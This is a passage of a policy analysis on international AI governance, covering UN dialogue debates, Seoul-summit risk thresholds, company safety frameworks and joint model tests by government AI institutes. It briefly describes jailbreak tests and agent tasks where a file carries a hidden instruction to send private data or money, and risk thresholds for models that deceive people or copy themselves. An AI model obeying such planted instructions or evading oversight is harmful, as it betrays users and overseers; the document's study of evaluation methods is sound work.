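Adding languages to a test creates a further disagreement over how to combine the results. Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 99% of the time in nine languages and 60% of the time in a tenth. Its average is 95.1%, so it passes if the threshold is an average of 95%, but fails if it has to reach 95% in every language. Countries that speak the first nine languages lose little by accepting the average, but the country that speaks the tenth gets a model that is internationally certified as safe even though it complies with four in ten dangerous requests in that country's language.

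Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, cited a precedent from her research on facial analysis, which found that widely respected test sets, including some from the US standards institute NIST, often did not represent people with dark skin or people from the Global South. Researchers had believed they were making progress because the scores were good. She said NIST has since improved its tests. This kind of error can spread further through a test that many countries share than through one that a single country uses, because nobody is left running a different test that might expose it.

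### How far the replies go

These objections are more about who writes and runs a common test than about having one. Pakistan's delegate asked for common standards from open, collaborative bodies, and Latvia's delegate wanted shared methods because existing ones neglect small languages. The absence of a common test does not make Country C independent either. The Universal Postal Union, citing the scientific panel's preliminary report, told the session that most states already depend on AI systems they can neither inspect nor audit. With a published common test, C could at least see which questions the testers asked and in which languages.

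Speakers offered several remedies. Pakistan's delegate suggested shared tools, pooled expertise and cooperation across regions, which might let C use another country's laboratory. Qinghua Lu of the Australian research agency CSIRO, who sits on the scientific panel, pointed to a joint exercise in which members of the Network used a common method and each tested different languages. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it covers only languages whose speakers have a government with a testing team. Bogantes wanted countries to introduce the measures in stages, as their institutions allow. That works well for paperwork, because a country that starts late can copy others. It helps less with a dangerous model, which may be on sale in C years before C is ready to test it.

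All of this also needs money. Guterres said that private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars last year, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was negligible by comparison. More than 20 countries have nominated centres for a UN-supported training network, and Guterres promised to send the General Assembly recommendations for a global AI fund. Malhotra mentioned British support for 13 AI laboratories and for tools in more than 40 African languages, but that support doesn't necessarily enable countries to test foreign companies' models in those languages.

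### What the scientific panel found

Melahat Bilge Demirköz, another member of the panel, told the session that the panel had documented 40 governance models and ethical guidelines. They were highly fragmented and rarely tested, and only by the companies that develop the AI systems. Testing here means checking whether governance rules work in practice, whereas in the rest of the debate, including for Guterres and France, it means checking whether AI models are safe.

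The two questions are related, since a government can't tell whether its safety rule works unless it can measure the safety of the models the rule covers. CFG, a European think tank, made this connection in its written submission to the Dialogue and proposed that interoperability focus on shared methods for measuring whether rules work. Interoperability would then depend on some common evaluation.

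The panel also wants evaluators to assess the whole system, including its tools, users and operating environment, and not just the model. Lu said this matters for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, because two businesses can run the same agent with different data, permissions and safeguards. A benchmark score therefore gives only a first impression, and regulators also need evidence from real use. This is probably better science, but it gives countries much more to agree on. They would need a common set of prompts and settings, as they would to test a model alone, and also an agreed description of the office, hospital or bank in which the system works.

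Lu outlined a possible compromise. Countries would adopt common principles and methods and share their results, but each government would set its own threshold and keep out any system that exceeded it. Country C, for example, could use Country A's test with a stricter threshold.

Celeste Saulo, who heads the World Meteorological Organization, described a field in which shared evaluation has worked. National weather services have exchanged data for more than 150 years, and they trust one another's forecasts partly because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that followed. AI testers can check their results against everyday errors in the same way, but they can't wait for a catastrophe to find out whether a test for catastrophic risk was accurate, so governments have to judge that test by other means.

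### Which idea survived

Bogantes and Finlay kept both ideas in their closing summaries of the session. Finlay called for a shared minimum baseline, open benchmarks and independent third-party testing. Bogantes wanted to connect national approaches without imposing a single model, and also listed independent evaluation and shared methods.

The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces the four areas in which the co-chairs saw convergence emerging. The table compares how the resolution and those four areas treat the two ideas.

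| Stage | Compatible rules | Common evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | One of seven themes | Not among the themes |
| Guterres's speech, 6 July 2026 | Warning against incompatible rules | Common methods to evaluate and verify risks |
| Closing remarks of the session, 7 July | Connected national approaches | Independent testing, open benchmarks, shared methods |
| Areas of convergence, 8 September | "Inclusive and interoperable approaches" | Absent |

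The four areas correspond roughly to the meeting's four clusters. Three cover the opportunities of AI, the divides between countries, and human rights. The fourth cluster, which combined safe AI with interoperability, became a paragraph on international cooperation that still covers interoperability but leaves out testing. Safety appears elsewhere only in general terms, as a need to weigh opportunities against risks and to protect children.

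No government voted against common evaluation in Geneva, and the co-chairs were looking for points that nearly everyone could accept. Interoperability had an advantage because it is vague enough to suit both Brazil, which wants to protect its freedom to regulate, and Japan, which wants more countries to join the Hiroshima process. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues more broadly that the universal membership that gives the UN its legitimacy also makes substantive agreement harder.

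Countries also had different priorities. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to human rights law in their written statements, while the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. Access to AI technology was a recurring theme. A country mainly worried about getting access to advanced AI has less reason to work on a test that might keep a model off its market.

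Experts find independent testing easier to support. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes a discussion in which participants generally agreed that independent evaluators were needed beyond the government institutes. Two weeks after the co-chairs' summary, Bogantes and Finlay (2026) went further than they had in Geneva, writing in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* that companies should release new AI systems only after independent tests "against agreed thresholds of what they can do".

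The same article then lists steps that the UN could take immediately. Bogantes and Finlay ask for a formal link between the scientific panel and the Dialogue, a common reference baseline drawn from existing frameworks, and money to help poorer countries take part. They also want a few countries to try cross-border regulatory sandboxes, in which regulators from different countries supervise trials of a new product together, as financial regulators already do through the Global Financial Innovation Network. Agreed thresholds are not on the list, but a sandbox could be a practical way to start on common evaluation for AI, since two regulators who watch the same trial have to settle on its methods. Their agreement would cover only that product and would not bind anyone else.

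### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the co-chairs as Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea. The President of the General Assembly appointed them on 16 October 2026.

The co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue have a harder task than their predecessors. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), they must hold consultations in which governments "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The first co-chairs reported that governments still disagree about the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance,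 so even a list of priorities will take some negotiation.

The scientific panel has begun to publish thematic briefs and must present its findings again in New York. In mid-November the new co-chairs were still planning the months before the meeting. Governments could fulfil the mandate by naming the testing of frontier models as a priority area. That would put common evaluation on the agenda, where it was missing in 2025, and still leave each country free to choose its own test.

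## The shared risk thresholds promised in Seoul in 2024

Two years before the Geneva meeting, a smaller group of governments tried to agree on thresholds for AI risk. They did so through a series of AI summits that Britain started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. There, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious harm. They resolved to study the risks together, but each would build its own policies. When the governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, some of them went further and promised shared risk thresholds.

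### Three texts in two days

On the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, leaders of ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States) and the EU endorsed two texts. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they recognised "the importance of interoperability between AI governance frameworks" and supported the G7's Hiroshima code, but did not commit to changing any rules.

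The same leaders annexed a statement of intent on the science of AI safety, in which they applied the idea of interoperability to test methods as well as laws. The steps they had in mind included sharing or jointly creating evaluations and "associated criteria, where appropriate" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024, as published by Canada's government). The Network of government AI institutes grew out of this statement.

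The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which named two ways a frontier model could pose a severe risk. It could meaningfully help people outside any government to make or use chemical or biological weapons, or it could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, and to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

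The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented the Seoul promise as countries "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reported it in much the same way. The ministers' own wording was weaker. They expressed an "ambition of developing proposals for consideration", which left every country free to reject the proposals.

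The governments attached no consequence to crossing a threshold. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

China endorsed none of the three texts. The UK government noted that Chinese officials attended in person and joined the ministers' discussions, but MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) confirmed that China was not part of the agreement. Neither source gives a reason. Even if the agreement had fully succeeded, it would have left out one of the two countries that produce most of the world's notable AI models.

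### Five decisions behind one threshold

The ministers would have had to make at least five decisions to turn "meaningfully assist" into a threshold that two regulators would apply the same way. The table gives two reasonable options for each decision, using biological weapons as the example.

| Decision | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which capability? | Helping a student make a known pathogen | Helping a well-funded team design a new one |
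| Which test? | Written questions about laboratory methods | A trial in which volunteers do laboratory work |
| What level? | Any measurable improvement | Twice as many volunteers succeed |
| What baseline? | The tools available in 2021 | The best AI models of 2023 |
| What duty follows? | Added safeguards | No release |

Even if each of the five questions had only two possible answers, there would be 32 possible thresholds. The ministers partly answered one question by limiting the biological and chemical risk to that posed by "non-state actors", but that phrase covers both a lone student and a rich terrorist group.

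The choice of baseline can determine whether a law applies to a model. Suppose that testers ask students to carry out a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure. Out of every 100 students, 10 succeed with the tools of 2021, 20 with the best AI models of 2023 and 30 with a new model. Suppose also that a law restricts any model that at least doubles the success rate. The law applies if the baseline is 2021, because the new model triples that year's rate, but not if the baseline is 2023, because the new model raises that year's rate by only half.

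Governments could instead compare each model with the one before it, but then the risk could build up unnoticed. If each new model raised the success rate by half, four in a row would take it from 10 students to about 51 without any of them crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this but becomes harder to reproduce over time. A tester in 2030 would have to find volunteers who can work as people did in 2021, without the AI tools they have since come to rely on.

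The ministers also left some doubt about what they wanted to measure. They defined a threshold as the point where risk would be severe without safeguards, which suggests testing the model without them. But their possible criteria for assessing risk included the safeguards already in place, the setting in which people use the model and how many people it reaches. By those criteria, the same model could pose a severe risk as a free download but an acceptable one behind a company's filters.

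### Companies set their own thresholds

The day before the ministers' statement, 16 companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea had negotiated. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai among them. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

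Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit. The framework would define the thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. If no safeguard could bring the risk back below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. This consequence is much stronger than anything the ministers planned, but the commitment is voluntary and each company sets its own thresholds.

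Governments could still influence the companies' thresholds. According to an unofficial copy of the commitments in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), companies should take input on their thresholds from their home governments "as appropriate" and align those thresholds with relevant international agreements that those governments have joined. If the 27 countries had agreed on a threshold for biological weapons, they could have asked the companies to adopt it under this existing commitment.

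Two of the experts the British government quoted that day wanted more than each company setting its own thresholds. Yi Zeng, who directed the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, said it was vital to agree internationally on "red lines" beyond which AI development would be unacceptably dangerous without adequate safeguards.

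Many companies did publish a framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) draws on documents from Amazon, IBM, Nvidia and Samsung, among others, and on an xAI draft dated nine days after the summit in France closed. The elements METR identified include conditions for halting development and an intention to bring out a model's full capabilities during testing. As with crosswalks, though, similar headings can cover different requirements.

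### Two definitions of a biological danger

OpenAI and Anthropic both have thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists these weapons as one of three areas in which the company tracks dangerous capabilities. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has one threshold for existing weapons and another for new ones. The table compares Anthropic's two thresholds with OpenAI's "High" threshold, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*.

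| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, existing weapons | Anthropic, new weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background | A well-funded team, with support from recent PhDs |
| What they can then do | Create a known threat | Create or obtain a weapon, and deploy it | Design and deploy a weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 |
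| How much help counts | "Meaningful" assistance | "Significantly" helping | Replacing one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Baseline | Tools available in 2021 | None given | Best AI models of 2023 |

OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for existing weapons can give different results, even though they are close enough that a crosswalk would probably match them. A model that helps a biology student grow a known pathogen, but is useless for spreading it, appears to meet OpenAI's definition, but it doesn't meet Anthropic's, which also requires help with deploying the weapon.

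The baselines differ too. OpenAI's dates from before ChatGPT and so excludes modern chatbots, while Anthropic's baseline for new weapons includes the chatbots of 2023. In the example with the students, a new model looked twice as helpful against OpenAI's baseline as against Anthropic's.

Neither company puts a number on "meaningful" or "significantly", and AI Lab Watch, a blog that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found it unclear which capability OpenAI's threshold describes. The tests don't make the threshold clear either. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical evaluations, from troubleshooting in virology to predicting how a protein will function. A government that wanted to adopt OpenAI's threshold would still have to decide which of the eight mattered most and what score was too high.

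### Paris and New Delhi

The ministers' proposals were due by the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. The summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI contained no thresholds for severe risk and no plan to continue the work on them. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, as Business Standard reported. China signed, according to The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

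The two governments that refused had different complaints. A British spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't do enough to address the harder questions of national security. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. Both countries had changed government since Seoul, Britain in July 2024 and the United States three weeks before the Paris meeting, so the politicians who had backed the plan were no longer in office.

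A year later, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi won wide support for its declaration (2026), which lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency as endorsers. They include the United States, China, Britain and Russia. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and organisations.

This required a text with very little about safety. The participants recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and the development of a Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks that anyone can adapt. The declaration contains no thresholds, and the word "risk" doesn't appear in it.

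| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China | Thresholds for severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | None |
| Seoul leaders, 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | None |
| Seoul ministers, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Proposals planned |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union | No | Yes | None |
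| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agency | Yes | Yes | None |

The United States and China have never endorsed the same summit text on thresholds. The word "interoperability" is also missing from the New Delhi declaration, and the participants stressed respect for national sovereignty instead. The table therefore doesn't show that governments always drop the harder idea and keep the easier one.

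The Week suggests that the proposals were missing in New Delhi because India widened the agenda from frontier risks to economic development and social inclusion. The summit was the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the countries there had more immediate concerns than the thresholds of a few American and Chinese companies. India's wider agenda can't be the whole explanation, because the proposals were already missing in Paris.

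The size of the later summits doesn't fully explain it either, since the 27 countries could have carried on by themselves. A likelier reason is that the ministers named no organisation to draft the proposals. The leaders' statement of intent was less ambitious, and it built on government institutes that already had staff and wanted to work together.

### Red lines now or later

Others have since asked governments to try again. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, more than 200 prominent figures, including Nobel laureates and AI researchers, issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross. Bogantes and Finlay, the co-leads of the Geneva session on safe AI, also called for tests against agreed thresholds.

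Some of the pressure now comes from the industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on the limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The baseline problem would arise again, because companies would first have to decide which human abilities to compare an AI model with.

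Anthropic's experience shows why a company might want governments to intervene. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, in its original 2023 policy the company committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It will follow some of the stricter measures only if it is confident its competitors are doing the same. A threshold that governments imposed on every developer would remove much of this problem.

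But the same policy gives a reason why it is too early to fix thresholds in detail. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough. It issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). If 27 countries had adopted the earlier wording, they would have needed a new round of negotiations to update it.

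A developer may also be unable to tell whether its own model has crossed a threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it judged that the model fell below its threshold for automating AI research, but said this was becoming harder to establish with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

Anthropic proposes instead that developers make a strong case that their models are safe, and that independent bodies or regulators judge whether the case is good enough. It wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence. This is more flexible than a fixed test score, but it shifts the disagreement to what counts as a good risk assessment. Anthropic concedes that parties may have very different ideas about this.

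OpenAI's handling of its Astra model suggests that a threshold can be useful before the tests are ready. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyberattacks is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many", but on 7 August 2026 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model in all its agentic uses. On 1 September, after more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had crossed the threshold.

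Governments could adopt this rule and require safeguards as soon as a developer can't rule out a severe risk. They would still need to agree on how much testing the developer must do, since a company that runs few tests will find little reason to suspect such a risk.

The Astra case also shows why outsiders are uneasy about leaving thresholds to companies. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework that contained the threshold, and that its new monitoring required about 20% more computing power. A company facing such demands has a reason to move the threshold, and the Seoul commitments allow it to do so as long as it explains the change publicly. Governments could limit that freedom by adopting a rough threshold with a fixed date for revising it, but they have not yet made the five decisions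 this requires, and they would have to reopen them at every revision.

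## Joint tests of AI models by government institutes

While the plan for shared thresholds lapsed, the governments' testing institutes began to run tests together. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement and announced more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content. The Network has since been renamed. China is not among its members, which the UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States.

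The Network has published three joint exercises.

| Published | Led by | Models tested | Subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading, multilingual ability | 14, in one of the three tests |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 (27B) | Harmful requests, hacking | 10 |
| July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Unnamed | AI agents: data leaks, fraud, hacking | 9 |

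The United States took no part in the July 2025 exercise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no later exercise by the whole Network, though Singapore and South Korea have since run a smaller one by themselves.

None of the exercises had a pass mark, and no country's law depended on the outcome. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns readers not to treat the February results as a sign that any system was unsafe or fit for release. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), which also names Japan as a leader of the July exercise, describes the aim as better testing methods rather than a ranking of models. The low stakes made it easy for the institutes to cooperate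 and to disagree openly.

### Three scores for one model

In the autumn of 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download, the same set of school maths problems. All three first showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight. But the model scored 96.4% in the United States, 94.8% in Britain and 89.9% in Singapore, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The American and British teams estimated margins of error of about half a percentage point for their own scores, so chance is unlikely to explain Singapore's lower score.

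The three teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences in their scores to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to the software that extracted its final answer. A model may correctly work out that a shopper owes $18 and still get no credit, because the software can't find the number in the sentence or because the model reaches the limit before it states the answer. After the teams aligned their methods, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

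Nobody had a reason to defend the lower score once the teams had found the cause. The reading test was harder to settle. It includes questions that the given text doesn't answer, so that testers can see whether the model invents something. Each team wrote its own prompts on purpose:

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
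| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The score, called F1, combines how much of the model's answer is correct with how much of the correct answer it includes. If a law had set a threshold of 80, only the American institute would have found the model above it, even though none of the three institutes had made a mistake.

The American team had put more effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's best performance. Whether it should have done so depends on what the test is for. Testers should refine their prompts as a determined criminal would if they want to know what such a person could get from a model, but use ordinary prompts if they want to know what an ordinary customer gets. The institutes suggested reporting the range of scores across different prompting strategies. This gives researchers more information, but a law with a single threshold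 still needs a rule for picking one score from the range.

They also listed differences that can arise before anyone writes a prompt, such as testing a different version of the model or a copy compressed to run on cheaper hardware. If the model is downloadable, every laboratory can at least start from the same file.

### Ten languages and an automated grader

The February 2025 exercise tested whether models refuse harmful requests as reliably in other languages as in English. According to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes assembled 699 English prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards). They translated the prompts into nine languages, though only part of the set for some. Singapore gave both models the prompts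 and had a third AI model grade the answers. Speakers of each language then graded the same answers.

The human graders accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 points behind. The models were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, the English scores were unexpectedly low, about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 for the other. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 points in a single category, so a government whose citizens speak Kiswahili would learn little from a model's English score.

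The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers, 15.0% of the Telugu and 10.6% of the Mandarin. It was most often wrong about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. For example, one user had a lock of a named man's hair and asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the hair would need for the test to work and advised talking to a lawyer. The automated grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it seemed to encourage the test.

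This could easily decide whether a model passes. If the automated grader were too lenient in every case of disagreement, a model that human graders passed on 70% of the Japanese prompts would have an automated score of almost 89%.

Human grading is also imperfect. Vij and colleagues report that some graders changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again, and that most languages had few people to check each other's work. In its February summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes recorded disagreements over what was acceptable, even within one language and despite detailed guides.

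Other disagreements came from differences in national law. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese answers, pointed out that Eliot's work has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, 50 years after his death, so helping someone copy the poem there is acceptable. Where copyright lasts 70 years after an author's death, the same answer would be a failure until 2036. Because the right answer differs between countries, better translation would not resolve the disagreement.

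### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The July 2025 exercise, which the Network published during a meeting in Vancouver, moved from testing chatbots to testing AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on both parts of the exercise. Singapore led the part on data leaks and fraud, in which two models each attempted 156 tasks in English and eight other languages.

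The testers gave each agent a task and a set of simulated tools, such as an email account. The agent could call a tool, read the result and decide what to do next until it produced a final answer. Two AI graders and a human then assessed the whole record, since an agent can do harm before giving an innocent-looking answer. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The last group were harmless tasks that an agent could easily handle badly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password.

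The larger model passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%, much less than the two chatbots scored in February. Seah and colleagues think agents are probably harder to make safe than chatbots, but warn that the two exercises used different models and tasks. The exercises also counted passes differently. An agent failed if it refused a harmless request, and in the last group of tasks it also failed if it couldn't operate the tools. Technical failures affected about 30% of the harmless tasks in English.

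A pass rate that counts both unsafe behavior and lack of skill as failures can give a less safe agent the better safety score. For example, an agent that completes 90 of 100 harmless tasks but leaks a password in the other ten scores 90%, while an agent that leaks nothing but fails 30 of the tasks because it can't work the tools scores 70%.

The AI graders did worse than in February. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili had the most disagreements. Both graders were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin they were stricter than the humans, so a regulator couldn't correct their scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

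Even teams working from the same results can report different numbers. The Canadian chapter on Farsi gives the larger model's English pass rate as 57.1%, while the French chapter gives it as 60%. The report doesn't explain the difference, but graders were allowed to mark a case as impossible to assess, and excluding eight such cases from the 156 would raise the rate from 57.1% to 60%.

Translation was harder than for chatbots because the tools agents use are computer code. If a translator changes a name in the task but not in the tool, the agent fails for a reason unrelated to safety. The teams also wanted the tasks to seem natural. Kenya had written ten new fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa. In the Hindi version, the translators replaced M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which made the tasks more realistic for Indian users but slightly changed the test.

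### Which settings changed the hacking scores

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. It ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The three members used two downloadable models, labelled E and F, and two sets of puzzles in which the agent has to defeat some form of computer security to find a hidden piece of text. The sets were Intercode, with 79 puzzles, and Cybench, with 40 of professional standard.

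The agents normally had ten attempts at each puzzle and could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The institutes then changed one setting at a time. They also varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

| Change | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|
| Prompts that encourage more reasoning | No significant effect overall; 1 to 6 points lower on Intercode |
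| Removing one of the tools for running code | Slightly lower |
| Doubling the token limit | Almost none |
| Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | About 39% lower for E on Intercode; little change for F |

Seah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that most settings mattered so little. The agents were good at working around a missing tool, for example by running Python through the remaining command line, though they used many more tokens. Model E often ran out of tokens on Cybench, but more tokens didn't help because it tended to repeat a plan that had already failed. These results may not hold for stronger models, which can use extra tokens better, and the report warns that a low token limit could hide what such models can do.

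Temperature affected the models differently, probably because model F had additional settings that limited its choice of words. Two laboratories that use the same temperature may therefore still run different tests if their other settings differ. (The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models by mistake.) South Korea also varied the temperature of the larger model used in the fraud and data-leak tests, and found no significant effect on its safety.

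The choice of puzzles affected E's score far more than any setting did. In one set of runs, E solved 67.5% of the Intercode puzzles and 10.5% of those in Cybench. A law that restricted any model scoring at least 60% "on a recognised hacking test" would apply to E if the regulator picked Intercode, but not if it picked Cybench.

Results also depend on how testers count repeated attempts. On Intercode, F solved 57% of the puzzles in some attempts but not in others, and E did so for 49%. A puzzle that a model solves in three attempts out of ten counts as 30% if testers take the average, but as a full success if one solution is enough. The average is a better guide to how a model performs for someone who asks once, but it understates what an attacker can achieve by trying repeatedly.

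Some failures were the testers' fault. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the test environment, such as a missing file or an unavailable service, in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

### How much a score can prove

Even a test without faults uses only a sample of the questions that testers could have asked. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the usual 95% margin of error is:

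margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a model that gets 60% of 200 questions right, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points. A score of 62% on the same test is therefore consistent with a true success rate from about 55% to 69%, so it can't show that the true rate is above a 60% threshold.

Testers would need about 2,300 questions to shrink the margin to 2 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many questions. In ten languages, native speakers would have to check 23,000 questions. Several of the Network's tests were much smaller. At a pass rate of 46%, the 156 agent tasks give a margin of about 8 points. A set of 40 puzzles like those in Cybench would give a margin of 15 points for a model that solved 60% of them.

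Repeating the same questions shows how consistent a model is, but not how it would have done on different questions. Ten attempts at each of 40 puzzles produce 400 results, but if the model always solves the same 24 and always fails the other 16, the last nine attempts add nothing. In the hacking tests, most of the benefit of repetition came from the first five attempts. The tests on harmful requests, data leaks and fraud mostly relied on a single run per language.

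Governments also have to agree on how to treat inconclusive results, or they could agree on every other detail of a test and still reach opposite verdicts. Suppose that three countries use the same 200 questions and the same threshold of 60%, and a model scores 62%. The first country restricts any model that scores above the threshold, so it restricts this one. The second restricts only models that it can show are above the threshold, so it doesn't restrict this one. The third restricts every model unless the test can rule out that it is above the threshold, so it would restrict this model and even one that scored 55%. OpenAI took the third approach when it tightened security around its Astra model because it couldn't rule out a critical level of hacking ability.

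### From test scores to real danger

Adding questions to a test reduces sampling error but doesn't make the test more realistic. According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts prepared, explains that current tests often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. Models' results may be inflated, or test conditions may differ too much from actual use.

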